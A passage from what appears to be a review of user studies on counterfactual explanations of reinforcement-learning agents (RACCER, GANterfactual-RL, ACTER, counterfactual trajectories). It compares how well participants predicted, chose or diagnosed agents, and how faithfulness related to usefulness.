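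Participants also had to decide which of the two agents would finish more cheaply and which would finish faster. RACCER's users were right 53.2% of the time and GANterfactual-RL's 58.6%, a difference that was not significant. Guessing would give 50%. In the Pac-Man study, counterfactuals also did not help people choose the agent that would score more points or survive longer. Huber and colleagues suggest that this choice requires knowledge of the game as well as of what influences the agent's actions. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but a reckless agent can score many points by eating blue ghosts.

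Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tried to explain an agent's policy by showing people whole runs. The agent had learned to reach a goal from one room of a grid world and usually failed when it started from another. Some participants watched ordinary runs, chosen at random or because they contained moments when the agent had high confidence in its action. Others watched "counterfactual trajectories", in which a separate program moved the agent to an unfamiliar position before the agent took over. Everyone then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and had to pick its real behaviour from three videos.

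| Runs shown beforehand | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% |
| Moments of high certainty | 14.6% |
| Counterfactual trajectories | 36.4% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Each group had only ten people. Participants who saw counterfactual trajectories did significantly better than those who saw the other two kinds of run, but hardly better than guessing. Those who saw ordinary runs did much worse than guessing. One of the two wrong videos showed an agent that succeeded, and these participants had probably seen their agent succeed every time. The runs were accurate records of the agent, but a poor guide to its behaviour in a room they did not cover. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed, the groups scored 63%, 64% and 69%, with no significant difference.

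Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER by asking 60 people, in two groups, to diagnose and correct crashes. Both groups studied ten crashes with explanations that identified which action to change, but only one group was told what the car should have done instead. Both groups then saw nine new crashes without explanations.

| | With the alternative action | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
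| Found an action that avoided the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

Knowing the alternatives did not help, perhaps because a solution to one crash gives little guidance about the next. ACTER may still help an engineer correct the specific crash it explains, but the study did not test this. The study also had no group without explanations.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Participants who saw ACTER's alternative actions rated their explanations more useful, detailed and actionable, and were more confident that they understood the agent. They were no better at diagnosing or correcting crashes. The difference in satisfaction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.0502). Because the researchers compared eight ratings, p-values such as 0.0465 for actionability are weak evidence, but the overall pattern supports their concern about false confidence.

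The Pac-Man study found the reverse. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's explanations understood the agents best but were not more satisfied than those who saw none. The test for higher satisfaction gave p = 0.996, which means the difference was clearly in the other direction. Average satisfaction was 3.20 out of 5 among participants who saw the older method's frames, compared with 3.77 among those who saw no explanations. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the generated pictures, and the effort of interpreting the pictures may also have lowered the ratings.

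In the Space Invaders study, all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including the 30 whose accuracy had fallen from 63% to 47%. Researchers therefore need to measure task performance as well as ask people what they think of an explanation. The choice of task also matters, since RACCER's users were better at predicting actions but no better at choosing between agents.

### Whether more faithful explanations helped more

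One measure of faithfulness for counterfactual frames is *validity*, the share of frames that make the agent take the intended action. Huber and colleagues measured it on their Pac-Man agents and on the two Space Invaders agents that Olson and colleagues had trained.

| Agents | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Three Pac-Man agents | 46–59% | 20–28% |
| Normal Space Invaders agent | 70% | 18% |
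| Faulty Space Invaders agent | 53% | 17% |

Choosing actions at random would match the target 20% of the time in Pac-Man, which has five actions, and 17% of the time in Space Invaders, which has six. The older method was therefore close to chance on Space Invaders. The test may have lowered all the scores, because these agents normally receive four successive frames, but the researchers gave them four copies of the generated frame, so nothing appeared to move.

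In two studies, the method with higher validity also gave users a better understanding. GANterfactual-RL beat the older method on both measures in Pac-Man. In the dragon game, all of RACCER's states were valid, compared with 58% of GANterfactual-RL's, and RACCER's users made better predictions. But the methods also differed in other ways, including how realistic their states were and how much they changed, so validity may not have caused the improvement.

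The results for Space Invaders show that more valid counterfactuals are not always more useful. The older method's frames rarely produced the intended action, yet 90% of the people who used them identified the faulty agent. The recorded frames did not help, even though they were real moments in which the agent had chosen another action, apart from any random exploratory moves. They often differed from the original frame in many ways at once, which made it hard to tell which difference mattered.

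A counterfactual implies that the changed objects matter and that the unchanged ones matter less. The generated frames often showed the wrong way to change the faulty agent's action, but they correctly showed the ship unchanged. People needed only the information about what stayed unchanged to find this particular flaw. Whether a more faithful explanation is more useful therefore depends on which of its implications the task relies on. Similarly, the faithfulness criteria of Shanklin and colleagues each test a different reading of an attribution.

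None of these studies varied faithfulness while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this by generating many frames with one method, testing each on the agent, and showing one group of participants the valid frames and another group invalid frames that look equally realistic. A third group shown gradient maps would also provide the missing evidence on whether those maps help people understand a policy.
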